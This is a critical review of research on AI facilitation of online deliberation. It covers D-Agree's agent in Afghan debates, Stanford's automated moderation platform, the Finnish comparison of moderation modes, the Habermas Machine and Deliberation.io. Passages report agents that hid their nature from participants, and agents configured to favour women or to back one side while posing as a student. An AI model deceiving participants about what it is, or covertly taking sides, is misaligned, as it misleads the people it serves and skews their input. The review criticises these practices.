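It isn't clear whether the same people took part in both periods. The statistical tests treat 746 people as two separate sets, so the second set may have contained keener writers. The researchers had five separate forums and could easily have removed much of this doubt by starting the agent in two or three of the cities and switching it on later in the others. A rise that followed the agent from city to city would have been hard to attribute to timing.

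The increases in ideas and pros are also hard to interpret because the counts partly measure whether people did what the agent asked. D-Agree's own classifier labelled the posts, and the agent often asks for the merits of an idea. Someone who answers has probably written a pro, even if the answer adds little to the discussion. No authority had promised to read the results, so the study has no evidence on responsiveness.

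### Women and men after the fall of Kabul

Hadfi, Okuhara and colleagues (2023), in *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates*, avoided the problem of timing by randomly assigning 240 Afghans to groups of four for a two-hour discussion in English. They discussed the fall of Kabul in August 2021, including whether Afghans and other countries would recognise the Taliban-led government as legitimate. Groups were all women, all men or mixed, and some groups of each type had the agent. Participants saw each other only as "Ms. A" or "Mr. B", so they knew each other's sex but not their names.

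The clearest result is that groups of women with the agent produced more ideas than those without it (p < 0.0001). They also used a more varied vocabulary. This is much stronger evidence than the before-and-after comparisons, although it still concerns how many ideas the software counted, not how good they were. Men in all-male groups with the agent also used a more varied vocabulary than men in all-male groups without it, and they produced more ideas than men in mixed groups without it.

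In mixed groups, the researchers gave the agent a different setting. Elsewhere it was neutral, but here it reacted more positively to women's posts. The purpose was to test whether support from the agent could counteract any inhibition women felt in front of men. (The methods describe a tendency to favour women, while the results describe an agent that "uniquely addresses" them, so how far the favouritism went is uncertain.)

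Hadfi and colleagues report, based on counts of replies, that women in these groups engaged more with other participants, both female and male, when the agent was present. The paper reports no significant increase in the issues, ideas, pros or cons that women contributed when the agent was added to a mixed group. The significant differences all involve women-only groups with the agent, which produced more ideas, pros and cons than women did in mixed groups with the agent.

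A mixed group of four has fewer women than a women-only group, so if the researchers counted contributions per group, women in mixed groups would have lower totals even if each woman wrote just as much. The agent also behaved differently in the two kinds of group, so the presence of men was not the only difference. To find out whether favouring women helps, the study would have needed mixed groups with a neutral agent, and it had none.

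The title's claim therefore holds for women talking among themselves, but in mixed debates it holds only if "contribution" means replying to other people. That limits its use for most public consultations, which put men and women in the same forum. A city could open a separate forum for women, and the results give some support for putting an agent in it. But then men wouldn't hear the women's arguments or have to answer them.

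The paper's explanation is that women hold back in front of men, especially when they would have to question or attack an opinion. That is plausible in Afghanistan, but the researchers did not ask the women whether they felt inhibited. A more ordinary explanation for the results in women-only groups is that the agent kept asking for ideas and the women, whom the researchers paid to take part, supplied them.

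### Prejudice between ethnic groups

The fourth study looked at people's attitudes towards each other. In 1954, the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed the contact hypothesis, which holds that prejudice falls when members of hostile groups meet under good conditions, such as equal status, a shared goal and the support of an authority. Unsupervised contact can make relations worse, as earlier research in Afghanistan had suggested. *E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether D-Agree's agent could supply some of the missing supervision.

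Researchers recruited 64 Pashtuns, 32 Tajiks and 32 Hazaras and put them in 32 single-sex groups of four. Each group had two Pashtuns and two people from one of the other communities, and participants' screen names showed their ethnicity. Eight groups had no agent. Each of the other 24 had the usual agent, one that prompted for issues, or one that prompted for ideas. In late May and June 2022, each group spent two hours drafting a proposal on Afghanistan's frozen assets, then three days on a plan to improve informal settlements.

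Participants answered the same questions before the discussions, after the first and after the second. For prejudice, they chose the closest relationship they would accept with someone from the other community, from marriage (1) to exclusion from the country (7). For anxiety, they rated how they would feel as the only member of their own community in a group, on six scales from 1 (for example, relaxed) to 5 (nervous). The average scores were:

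| Measure | Condition | Before | After two hours | After three more days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice (1–7) | Agent | 3.04 | 2.94 | 2.78 |
| Prejudice (1–7) | No agent | 2.50 | 2.84 | 3.00 |
| Anxiety (1–5) | Agent | 1.34 | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| Anxiety (1–5) | No agent | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.20 |

Among participants with the agent, prejudice fell by 0.22 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.38, which Sahab and colleagues call small to medium effects. Both changes differed from those in the condition without the agent (p = 0.012 for prejudice and p = 0.040 for anxiety). Participants with the agent also wrote more in the three-day discussion, averaging 26 ideas and about 1,900 words, compared with 20 ideas and about 1,500 words without it.

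The starting scores complicate the result for prejudice. People who were about to get the agent began at 3.04 and the others at 2.50. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but it was larger than any change that followed. Scores that happen to start high tend to fall when people answer again, and low ones tend to rise, even if nothing has happened in between. This regression to the mean would produce the same pattern as the table. By the end, the two conditions differed by only 0.22 points on prejudice, or about 0.15 standard deviations, and their anxiety scores were almost identical.

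Prejudice rose by half a point in the groups without an agent, which accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in how prejudice changed between groups with and without one. If that rise is real, the agent did more to keep prejudice from rising than to reduce it, which would fit the warning about unsupervised contact. But the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.069) and comes from only eight groups. The analysis also treats participants as independent, even though one hostile conversation could have changed the scores of all four people in a group.

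The three versions of the agent had similar effects, so the content of its prompts doesn't seem to explain the result. Sahab and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen the agent as representing the research institution, and so as the supportive authority in Allport's theory, but they leave this for future research to test. A few more messages in the conversation, or a sense that someone was watching, might also have produced these effects.

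The last survey came straight after the three-day discussion, so nobody knows whether participants felt any differently a month later or treated their neighbours differently. The researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance. They attribute this to doubts about whether they could do the research at all under the Taliban.

### Who could take part

Participants in the two randomised studies came from a narrow group. For the debate on the fall of Kabul, about 10,000 people answered an online call. The team found 5,898 eligible by age, education, English and computer skills, then tested their knowledge of Afghan society and politics. The final 240 were aged 20 to 30, had attended college or university, spoke at least intermediate English and used social networks. In the study of ethnic contact, 3,021 people registered and 1,226 met the criteria, which included having a degree and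 being aged 23 to 37. Only 146 of the 1,226 were women.

Most Afghans could not have met these requirements. Hadfi and colleagues put internet reach at 18% in 2020 and literacy at 37% (52% for men and 23% for women). The women in their study therefore came from a small minority of Afghan women. The experiment does not show whether women with less schooling would need an agent's encouragement more or would find its formal questions off-putting.

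Some of this selection was defensible. Sahab and colleagues chose people of similar age and education so that participants would have equal status, as Allport's theory requires. Participants needed English because D-Agree's software could process only English and Japanese. Random assignment makes the comparisons within each study fair but doesn't make the sample representative of the population.

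Unlike people in an ordinary consultation, participants were also paid. They received $12.50 for the two-hour debate and $30 for the longer study. Afghanistan's annual output per person was about $500 in 2019, so $30 was roughly three weeks' worth. The payment probably made participants more likely than unpaid residents to stay to the end and answer the agent's questions.

The unpaid consultations also had barriers. The software couldn't process Dari and Pashto, the country's two official languages, so the researchers left contributions in them out of their analysis of the gozar consultation of May 2020. Residents could post in their own language, but their points were missing from the classified results that went to policymakers. Haqbeen and colleagues add that most Afghan internet users may have had cheap plans that opened only Facebook, where the city advertised the consultation, and so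 couldn't reach D-Agree. They propose adding local languages, providing free internet access in neighbourhood halls and using human mediators. In an earlier discussion in Kabul, an official had transcribed residents' opinions from Dari into English.

Women made up 7% of participants in the first Kabul discussion, 17% in the gozar consultation and about 15% in the five cities. This is an improvement on mosque meetings that women could not attend, but still far from half. The agent can prompt people only after they have joined, so it does little for women who have no phone, can't read or would be in danger if a relative saw what they were writing.

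### An agent that hides what it is and takes sides

In the debate on the fall of Kabul, the researchers did not tell participants beforehand who the agent was, because people may behave differently when they know they are talking to software. Kyoto University's ethics committee approved the study, and all participants gave written consent.

Consent means less when people don't know something that might have changed their minds. These participants were discussing the legitimacy of a government that was punishing its opponents. Someone who received questions from an unexplained account might reasonably have wondered whether it belonged to a researcher, an official or an informer. She might then have written less or said something she did not believe, which would have been bad for both her and the data.

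Later work by the same group weakens the case for secrecy. In the study of ethnic contact, the researchers told participants about the agent by phone, named it "AI facilitator" and put "AI" in its profile picture. Participants with the agent still wrote more than those without it. Sahab and colleagues now say it is "of paramount importance" that people know they are talking to a program, and that trust and cooperation could suffer if they don't. Researchers who need some secrecy can disclose only part of the truth, as Ito's team did in its experiment with students. A city has even less excuse for hiding an agent, because it isn't running an experiment and needs residents to trust the result.

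The agent also responded more warmly to women than to men, and participants had no way of knowing this. A man and a woman who made the same proposal could get different responses, and a reader might then take the woman's proposal to be the better one. There is a case for treating the sexes differently if men's presence silences women, because a neutral facilitator leaves that inequality in place. A good human chair would encourage the women to speak, but that is different from reacting more warmly to what they say.

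The group had already tested a more aggressively biased agent with 16 graduate students, who debated taxation and globalisation in Myanmar. Everyone had a nickname, such as "reindeer", so the agent, called "dog", looked like another student. Among the 11 students who knew the subject, it supported those who agreed with the motion and criticised those who didn't, with messages such as "could you provide something more constructive?" One of the 11 changed position on taxation and none did on globalisation. The agent stayed neutral towards the other five, who knew little about the subject. Two of them changed position on taxation and one did on globalisation. In their 2021 paper, Hadfi and colleagues infer that a biased agent reinforces existing views. But people who know a subject probably change their minds less anyway, and the groups were tiny. The test is better evidence of how easily an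 operator can make an agent take sides than of how a biased agent affects participants.

In the mixed groups in Afghanistan, favouring women was unfair and was not shown to increase the number of ideas or arguments they contributed. A facilitator could try to help quieter participants with a rule that applies to everyone, such as inviting whoever has posted least to contribute. If women were holding back, they would get more of the invitations, and the organiser could publish the rule without embarrassment.

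## Automated moderation of small video groups: the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform is a video-calling website that researchers at Stanford University built for groups of 8 to 15. It follows a rule of inviting quiet people to speak, whoever they are. Unlike D-Agree, it adds no artificial participant to the conversation. Timers, buttons and on-screen messages perform most of a moderator's tasks, and the group votes on when to change the subject. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, the developers' own account, reports more than 30,000 participants between 2018 and 2025.

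Stanford built the platform partly to reduce costs and partly because human moderators were inconsistent. Alice Siu, who helps to run Stanford's deliberations, told the Friedrich Naumann Foundation that even after a lot of training, some moderators add their own views, which can deter people from saying what they think.

### Deliberative Polling

The developers designed the platform for Deliberative Polling, a method that James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s. A Deliberative Poll estimates what people would think about a policy if they had time, balanced information and others to discuss it with, whereas an ordinary poll records what they think now, often when they have hardly considered the policy.

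Organisers recruit a representative sample, survey it, and send its members briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. Participants then discuss the proposals in small groups, and each group writes questions for a panel of experts who disagree. At the end, participants answer the survey again. They don't have to reach a consensus, and the main result is the change in their individual answers.

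Some of that change might have happened anyway, so a good Deliberative Poll also surveys a control group that does not deliberate. Suppose support for a carbon tax rises from 40% to 55% among participants, but a heatwave in the same month raises it from 40% to 45% in the control group. If the two groups are otherwise alike, deliberation accounts for ten of the fifteen points.

Human moderators in these polls are instructed not to express opinions, add information, correct false statements or ask for a show of hands. This limited role makes them easier to replace with software than a mediator who must draft a statement everyone can accept, as AI systems such as the Habermas Machine do.

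### How a room runs without a moderator

Participants open a shared link, and the software fills one room at a time with people drawn at random from those who have arrived. Latecomers tend to end up together in the last rooms. If parents of small children or people with poor connections are more often late, those rooms will be less mixed than the others.

Everyone starts with their microphone off. Someone who presses "Request to Speak" gets 45 seconds, or joins a queue that the whole room can see. After speaking, they can rejoin at the back. Anyone can also interrupt for 15 seconds, which pauses the speaker's timer. People mostly use this to report a sound problem or ask for clarification.

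The platform sends messages, which its developers call nudges, to encourage people to speak. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, everyone in the room gets one. Someone who has been silent for a set time, typically three minutes, gets a private one, such as "What are your thoughts on the proposal being discussed?" A human moderator, by contrast, usually has to encourage a quiet person in front of the group, which can be embarrassing.

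The software also keeps the group to its agenda. In an hour-long session, it reserves 15 minutes for writing questions to the experts, and audio instructions take about five. That leaves about 40 minutes, so it initially allots about ten to each of four equally weighted topics. If the software ends the first discussion after 12 minutes, 28 minutes remain, and each of the other three topics gets 9 minutes and 20 seconds.

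Participants can press "Move On" to start a private poll on leaving a topic early. The motion passes if more than half of those who respond agree, with a minimum of two votes. In a room of ten where only three people respond, two of them can end the discussion.

To choose questions for the experts, each participant proposes one and then ranks everyone's proposals. The software converts the ranks into points and adds them up. The group improves the leading questions and then votes on which two to submit.

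To detect abuse, the software transcribes what people say, checks it against a list of words and gives it a toxicity score. If the software or a participant flags someone as abusive, the platform polls the others in the room and passes the case to a human supervisor, who can send the speaker a message, mute them or remove them. This is more cautious than D-Agree, which hides a whole thread before anyone has checked it.

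The platform replaces the moderator in each room, but the event still needs staff. Supervisors watch a page that lists every room and how long it has been silent, and a helpdesk deals with technical problems. Supervisors can also enter a room unseen, which is useful for checking a complaint, but people discussing a sensitive subject should know in advance that an organiser may be listening.

### Which parts use AI

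Fishkin and his colleagues often call the platform an "AI-assisted moderator", but fixed rules do most of the moderating:

| Task | Method | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forming groups | Random draw from those who have arrived | None |
| Sharing speaking time | Queue and 45-second limit | None |
| Encouraging quiet people | Timer and prewritten messages | Finds the least-discussed argument, which some messages mention |
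| Changing topic | Group votes and time limits | None |
| Detecting abuse | Word list, toxicity score and participants' reports | Transcribes and scores speech |
| Choosing questions for experts | Votes in each room, then a selection across rooms | Can select or write questions that represent many rooms |

An organiser can explain the rules on one page, and participants can see whether the queue is fair. The AI has little scope to influence the discussion because it doesn't compose the nudges. Any neglected argument mentioned in a nudge comes from the briefing materials, which the organisers have already checked.

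The software has changed over time, so results from one year may not apply to the next. The platform only began using nudges that mention a specific argument in May 2022. In the Chilean and American deliberations of 2021, the nudges were generic, and AI played an even smaller role than it does now.

A more serious fault began in February 2025 and lasted a year. It stopped nudges from appearing on participants' screens, but the system still logged them as shown. The developers' list of large events includes 12 deliberations, with about 6,100 participants in total, between April and December 2025 alone. The platform skips some nudges at random so that researchers can measure whether the rest make people speak. Anyone who ran that test on data from the faulty year without knowing about the fault would wrongly conclude that nudges have no effect.

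### Chile Delibera and the effect of deliberating

In March 2021, the platform hosted Chile Delibera, a national Deliberative Poll on the country's constitution. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* lists five sessions and 564 participants, counting everyone assigned to a room, whether or not they completed the surveys. The schedule included 7.5 hours of small-group discussion, and the average participant attended 4.8 of them. Rooms had about 11 people at a time.

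These figures show that the software could run a national event in Spanish with groups of the intended size. Chile Delibera had no human moderators, so the figures can't be used to compare the quality of its discussions with that of human-moderated ones.

A larger American study, *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2025), measured changes of opinion against a control group. In a Deliberative Poll about climate and energy in September 2021, a nationally representative sample of 962 people deliberated in 104 small groups on the platform. The control group, a separate sample of 661 people from the same survey panel, only answered the questionnaires.

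Participants' average answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 policy questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. On many questions, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more open to new nuclear power plants.

The researchers compared participants with the control group on the 27 questions that most divided the parties. Participants' answers changed significantly more on 22 of them. The researchers also averaged the 27 answers into a score from 0 (most favourable to climate action) to 10 (least favourable). According to their regression, a participant who started at 8 moved about 1.1 points further towards climate action than a similar person in the control group. For someone who started at 2, the difference was 0.1. The parties moved closer together mainly because the people most sceptical of climate policy changed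 their minds.

The comparison may be biased because people who agree to spend hours discussing climate policy may be more open to persuasion than people who only fill in a survey. The researchers drew two separate samples and weighted them to match, but weighting by age or party can't fully correct for that difference. The platform's developers describe a better design from Norway, in which everyone had agreed to deliberate and two groups discussed different topics, each serving as the other's control.

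### Voting a year later

Fishkin and colleagues surveyed both groups again in October 2022, shortly before the congressional elections, to find out whether participants had become "deliberative voters", people whose votes follow from their considered views on policy. Since Democrats favour more climate action, a voter who cares about climate change has a reason to want a Democratic Congress.

Among people who said climate was of the highest importance to their vote, those who had deliberated were 10% more likely to support Democratic control of Congress than those who had not. Among people who said it was of no importance, those who had deliberated were 23% less likely to do so. Deliberation seemed to tie people's party preference more closely to how important they considered climate. The researchers found no similar pattern for crime or threats to democracy, which participants had not discussed.

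However, people rated the importance of climate after the deliberation, which may have changed their ratings. Someone who still considers climate irrelevant after a weekend on climate policy is probably a firmer sceptic than someone in the control group who gives the same answer without much thought. The comparison may therefore be between different kinds of people, even though the researchers adjusted for party and earlier opinions.

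The researchers also estimated how much changes in worry, beliefs and knowledge about climate had increased the issue's importance to people's votes. Each estimate was 0.1 points or less on a scale from 0 to 10. The evidence is therefore much stronger for an effect on opinions straight after deliberation than for an effect on elections a year later. The survey asked which party people wanted to control Congress, not how they voted.

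None of these results show the effect of automating the moderator, because no group in the study had a human one. Fishkin and colleagues note that participants rate the platform at least as highly as projects with human moderators, but those projects also differed in topic, year and participants. The developers compared the platform's first large test, in Japan in 2020, with an earlier in-person event on a similar topic. They found similar satisfaction and preliminary signs that women and men took part more equally online. That difference could come from the software, the people who took part, or meeting from home.

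### A direct comparison in Finland

The best evidence on automation comes from Finland's Citizens' Parliament of November 2023. Grönlund, Herne and colleagues invited 30,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 2,333 volunteered and 671 took part (*Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*, 2024). The participants were similar to the population in sex, language and region, but 39% were under 35, compared with 24% of Finns.

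The researchers randomly assigned 237 people to the Stanford platform, 234 to Zoom calls with human moderators and 200 to human-moderated groups in a Helsinki hotel. Everyone spent a weekend discussing four citizens' initiatives to legalize cannabis, limit fuel prices, abolish a tax on diesel vehicles and run a trial of supervised drug-use rooms. The human moderators had attended four training sessions and were to step in only if a discussion stalled, someone dominated or stayed silent, or people were disrespectful.

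Jäske's (2024) presentation of the early results, *Demokratiateemaryhmä*, gives the average support for each initiative on a scale from 0 to 10 and the share of factual questions that people answered correctly. The satisfaction figures in the table below come from Grönlund and colleagues.

| Measure | Stanford platform | Zoom, human moderator | In person, human moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-use rooms, before and after | 5.5 → 6.2 | 5.4 → 5.9 | 5.7 → 6.7 |
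| Legal cannabis | 4.1 → 5.4 | 4.0 → 5.0 | 4.1 → 5.6 |
| Limits on fuel prices | 7.5 → 7.1 | 7.3 → 5.9 | 7.0 → 5.2 |
| Abolishing the diesel tax | 6.2 → 5.5 | 6.2 → 5.0 | 6.0 → 4.2 |
| Correct answers | 31% → 51% | 32% → 58% | 30% → 54% |
| Very or fairly satisfied | 83% | 93% | 95% |

Opinions moved in the same direction in all three conditions. In *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode*, Herne and Grönlund conclude that the amount of change differed slightly, but that overall the type of moderation did not affect the outcome.

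That is a fair summary for the two drug initiatives, where opinions changed slightly more on the platform than on Zoom. It is less convincing for fuel prices, where support fell by 0.4 points on the platform and by 1.4 on Zoom. That gap is large for groups of this size, although Jäske's figures predate the full statistical analysis. If parliament had commissioned only the automated version, it would have learned that informed citizens strongly supported limits on fuel prices, while the Zoom version would have shown much weaker support.

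Jäske notes that participants found fuel taxation technical and harder to discuss than drugs. A human moderator may be better at keeping a difficult discussion going, and 45 seconds may be too short to explain how a fuel tax works. Nobody has tested either explanation. A larger change of opinion isn't necessarily a better-informed one, but people on the platform also learned slightly less than those on Zoom.

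The participants' ratings also favoured human moderators. People on the platform were the least likely to feel that they had an important role, that they could say what they really thought, and that others listened to them. They also rated the moderation as less even-handed and said that others gave reasons for their opinions less often. This counts against the argument that software is fairer because it treats everyone identically. The ratings were still high, though. Participants across all three conditions rated the even-handedness of the moderation 8.7 out of 10 on average.

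Meeting in person affected satisfaction more than having a human moderator did. Grönlund and colleagues report that 70% of participants at the hotel were very satisfied, compared with 46% on Zoom and 39% on the platform. The hotel groups also had free meals and could talk during breaks, so their moderators don't fully explain their higher satisfaction.

The comparison between the platform and Zoom is the closest available test of automation, but people on the platform both lacked a human moderator and had to use its queue and timer. An organiser therefore can't yet tell whether the lower ratings come from the missing moderator or from having to press a button and wait to answer someone. Researchers could separate the two effects by putting human moderators in some of the platform's rooms.

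A second randomised comparison was run in Nepal in May 2025, with an audio-only version of the platform. The developers say it mostly confirmed the Finnish findings. But the Nepalese discussions took place during the year when nudges did not appear, so the comparison tested the platform without one of its main tools for involving quiet people.

The Finnish event also provides some evidence of responsiveness, since parliament helped to organise and pay for it. The researchers sent a statement on the fuel initiatives to the parliamentary finance committee, which heard from Grönlund and Herne in February 2024. The hearing on drugs had not yet taken place when they published their report that April. A committee hearing is a more definite response than Nagoya's forum received, but it doesn't show that the participants' views changed a decision.

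### Whether equal speaking time is enough

The queue gives everyone the same chance to speak, but people don't use it equally. In May 2021, the platform hosted a two-day deliberation among young Americans, mostly students, on electoral reform, climate jobs and inequality. About one in ten never spoke on the first day. Among those who spoke, men spoke 34% longer than women of the same race and level of education on the first day, and 54% longer on the second. University graduates also spoke longer than undergraduates. People with less education than the undergraduates were more likely to stay silent on the first day, but those who spoke on the second day spoke 26% longer than undergraduates.

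This event had no human-moderated groups, so it is unclear whether the gaps would have been smaller or larger with a human moderator. The Finnish researchers' published results leave this unclear too, because they compare participants' ratings of the discussions but not how long women and men spoke.

The developers tried a queue that gave some people priority. It made speaking time slightly more equal, but testers preferred a queue whose order they could understand, and the developers chose that instead. A participant who keeps dropping down the list for no visible reason might well think the software is biased. The drawback of the chosen queue is that confident people can keep rejoining it.

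Equal speaking time does not show that participants had equal influence. Political theorists such as Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young argued in the 1990s that deliberation favours people who are used to making formal arguments, and that listeners give more weight to high-status speakers. A lawyer and a cleaner may each speak for three minutes while the group takes up everything the lawyer says and ignores the cleaner.

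The developers' design partly addresses this concern, because equal participation is only one of its principles. Everyone sees the same arguments for and against a proposal on screen, so participants don't need to be practised debaters to raise one. Nudges can draw attention to arguments the group has neglected. The developers have also used an LLM to estimate the quality of each contribution, though they describe the results as somewhat noisy.

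Nudges help most with arguments the organisers thought of in advance. If the briefing about a bus stop omits passengers with walking frames, the nudges won't cover them either, and someone who knows about them still has to speak up and persuade the others to listen.

There is some evidence that speaking for longer does not bring more influence. In the American student deliberation, researchers checked whether each group's average opinion moved towards the initial views of its more advantaged members. It did so in 48% to 58% of cases, depending on how they defined advantage, which is not far from the 50% expected by chance. But this measures only the direction in which the group's opinion moved, not whether people felt ignored. In Finland, that feeling was most common in the groups without a human moderator.

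## AI that drafts a group's common statement: the Habermas Machine and Deliberation.io

A Deliberative Poll ends with a survey, but other consultations need a text that most participants can accept, such as a recommendation to a council. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities trained an AI system, the Habermas Machine, to draft such a text. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and reports tests of it on people in the United Kingdom.

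### From private opinions to a group statement

Participants work in groups of about five but never talk to each other. Each person spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One LLM then drafts 16 candidate statements on behalf of the group. A second, smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the statements. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner.

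The system repeats this process to produce several statements, and the participants themselves rank them. Each participant then privately criticises the top-ranked statement. The system uses the opinions and criticisms to draft new statements, which the participants also rank. Finally, they choose between the top statements from the two rounds. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model from 2022. The team trained them on discussions among 2,473 people. The first model learned from statements that earlier groups had rated highly, and the second mainly from how individuals had ranked statements.

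The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs. Suppose five residents disagree about the bus stop outside the care home, and the LLM has drafted three statements, to keep the stop, move it fifty metres or close it. The second model predicts these rankings:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Keep | Move | Close |
| Two | Close | Move | Keep |
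| One | Move | Keep | Close |

"Move" has the fewest first choices, but it wins because three of the five residents prefer it to "keep" and three prefer it to "close". Near-copies of a statement don't split its vote. If the LLM had drafted two versions of "move", each would beat the other statements 3–2, so one of them would win.

Statements can also beat each other in a circle. In a group of nine, "keep" might beat "move" 7–2, "move" might beat "close" 6–3, and "close" might beat "keep" 5–4. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, scoring each chain by the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest victory. The chain from "keep" through "move" to "close" scores 6, and the direct victory of "close" over "keep" scores 5, so "keep" wins.

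The result depends on how well the model predicts the rankings. If it wrongly predicted that the fifth resident would put "keep" first and "move" second, "keep" would win the original example 3–2. Participants can correct such a mistake with their own votes, but only if the better statement is among the few they see.

### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. Mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that the group liked best. For each question, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

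This is a modest lead over paid amateurs. It is little evidence of how the machine would compare with professional mediators, who would normally also talk to the participants. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against the amateurs' 105, and participants tended to favour longer statements. They still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

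A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The article's summary describes this as an advantage in "perceived fairness". But the panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view, probably the two qualities a council would care about most.

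The criticism stage helped. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, but some of the new statements came from a version of the system that had not received them. Participants still preferred the statements that used their criticisms.

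### Whether groups agreed more

Tessler and colleagues also asked participants before and after the session how much they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". They measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages who agreed and disagreed. A group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points, and a unanimous group scores 100.

Agreement rose by about eight points on average. When one person in a group of five switches to the majority side, the score rises by 40 points, so the average effect equals one such switch in every five groups. In the first of the three main sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

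The researchers compared this with 75 groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statement. Agreement in those groups did not change. This is good evidence that a common statement increases agreement more than reading other people's views does. But members of those groups couldn't reply to each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether the machine brings people closer together than an ordinary conversation would.

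Tessler and colleagues suggest that private mediation itself may cause opinions to converge, whoever drafts the statement. In an exploratory analysis, opinions also converged when the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. They see the machine's main advantages as speed, fairness and scale. It drafts a statement in seconds, while people need several minutes. But they tested it only on groups of up to five, and using it with hundreds of people is still a proposal.

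### The treatment of minority views

To measure how much weight the statements gave to the minority, the researchers used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a line between "disagree" and "agree". If the minority's opinions average 0 on this line and the majority's average 100, a statement at 71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29.

That was the average weight in the first statements, and minorities made up an average of 29% of their groups. In the statements revised after the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. So the machine didn't simply write down what the majority wanted, and its revisions gave minorities somewhat more than their proportional share.

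But a statement's position on a line doesn't show which reasons it includes. A statement about the bus stop could be exactly between the two sides and still leave out the passengers with walking frames. The measure is also rough, since it accounts for only about 41% of the variation in participants' reported positions.

People's own opinions moved the other way, towards the majority. Depending on the set of groups, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. Some of this may be persuasion and some may be conformity. The researchers found no sign that groups moved further towards the majority when more of the statements leaned that way, which counts against the simplest conformity explanation.

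### The 200 people in the virtual assembly

Most of the study's 5,734 participants were not involved in its best-known parts. The comparison with human mediators had 439 participants, and the "virtual citizens' assembly" had 200, or 3.5% of the total. Only the assembly's members were selected to represent the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. Most of the other participants came from a crowdsourcing website.

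The assembly met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions. Group agreement rose, as in the main experiments. On five of the nine questions, opinions also moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

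The assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding stage, and no public authority was waiting for its conclusions. The machine can't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. For example, a group that wrongly believed the bus stop had only three users a day could agree on a clear, balanced statement that repeated the mistake.

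### Deliberation.io's modules

Deliberation.io is an open-source website that researchers at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began developing in 2024. Its developers include Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, who made the cost argument for AI facilitation. Organisers build a consultation from ready-made modules, including rating scales, text boxes and votes on other people's comments. Voting on comments is also central to the older platform Polis.

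One module, AI Socratic Dialogue, asks participants about their opinions in private. Pei, Enríquez and colleagues report in *DELIBERATION.IO* that it led people to write more thoughtful arguments than comparison tasks did. *Beyond argumentation* describes two preregistered experiments on the dialogue with 5,000 participants. In one, people with extreme positions on gun regulation related to mental health became more moderate after the dialogue than after writing a reflection alone or having an AI correct their grammar.

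This might be welcome in a deliberation, but it complicates a consultation. A city that wants to know what residents thought before they used its chatbot has to ask them beforehand. It could then publish their answers from before and after.

Another module, Face of the Crowd, shows how participants' answers are distributed. In a randomised experiment on whether the military should act against peaceful protesters, the display increased agreement, across party lines, that peaceful protest needs protection. It also made people more willing to sign a petition or contact their representatives.

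The display could help people who wrongly believe that hardly anyone shares their view. But under open participation, it shows only the opinions of those who have already answered. If forty software developers were the first to answer a question about AI, the next resident would see only their opinions, which might be very different from those of the city as a whole.

In a pilot study, participants who saw comments similar to their own views first and more different ones later considered the process more legitimate, and felt better represented, than those who saw comments in random order. Since the organiser had changed only the order, a high legitimacy score doesn't necessarily mean that participants had more influence.

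### The test of Dynamic Deliberation

Dynamic Deliberation uses AI-written group statements in an online discussion with several rounds. Participants submit short comments and vote on each other's. An LLM drafts a statement of what the group seems to agree on, and participants vote on it. The LLM also proposes a question for the next round, aimed at extending the agreement.

The second task gives the AI considerable influence. An AI that looks for areas where agreement is likely will tend to avoid the hardest disagreements. For example, if most residents agree that people at the care home need a bus, the AI might next ask where the stop should go. That could lead to a practical compromise, but the discussion would leave out residents who want to close the stop to save money.

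The developers tested the method in an experiment with two rounds of discussion about using military force against peaceful protesters. Between rounds, some participants received an AI-written statement and a new question, while the control group continued with the original question. *Beyond Moderation* reports that the AI led to more nuanced discussions, and that participants preferred both the discussions and their outcomes. The effects were strongest among people whose initial views were most extreme. The abstract doesn't include the sample size or the size of the effects, so the effects can't be compared with the Habermas Machine's eight points.

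The control condition also makes the result hard to interpret, because people who discuss the same question twice will probably repeat themselves. Any sensible new question might have made the second round more varied. Comparing the AI's follow-up question with one written by a person or drawn from a prepared list would show how much the AI's choice contributed.

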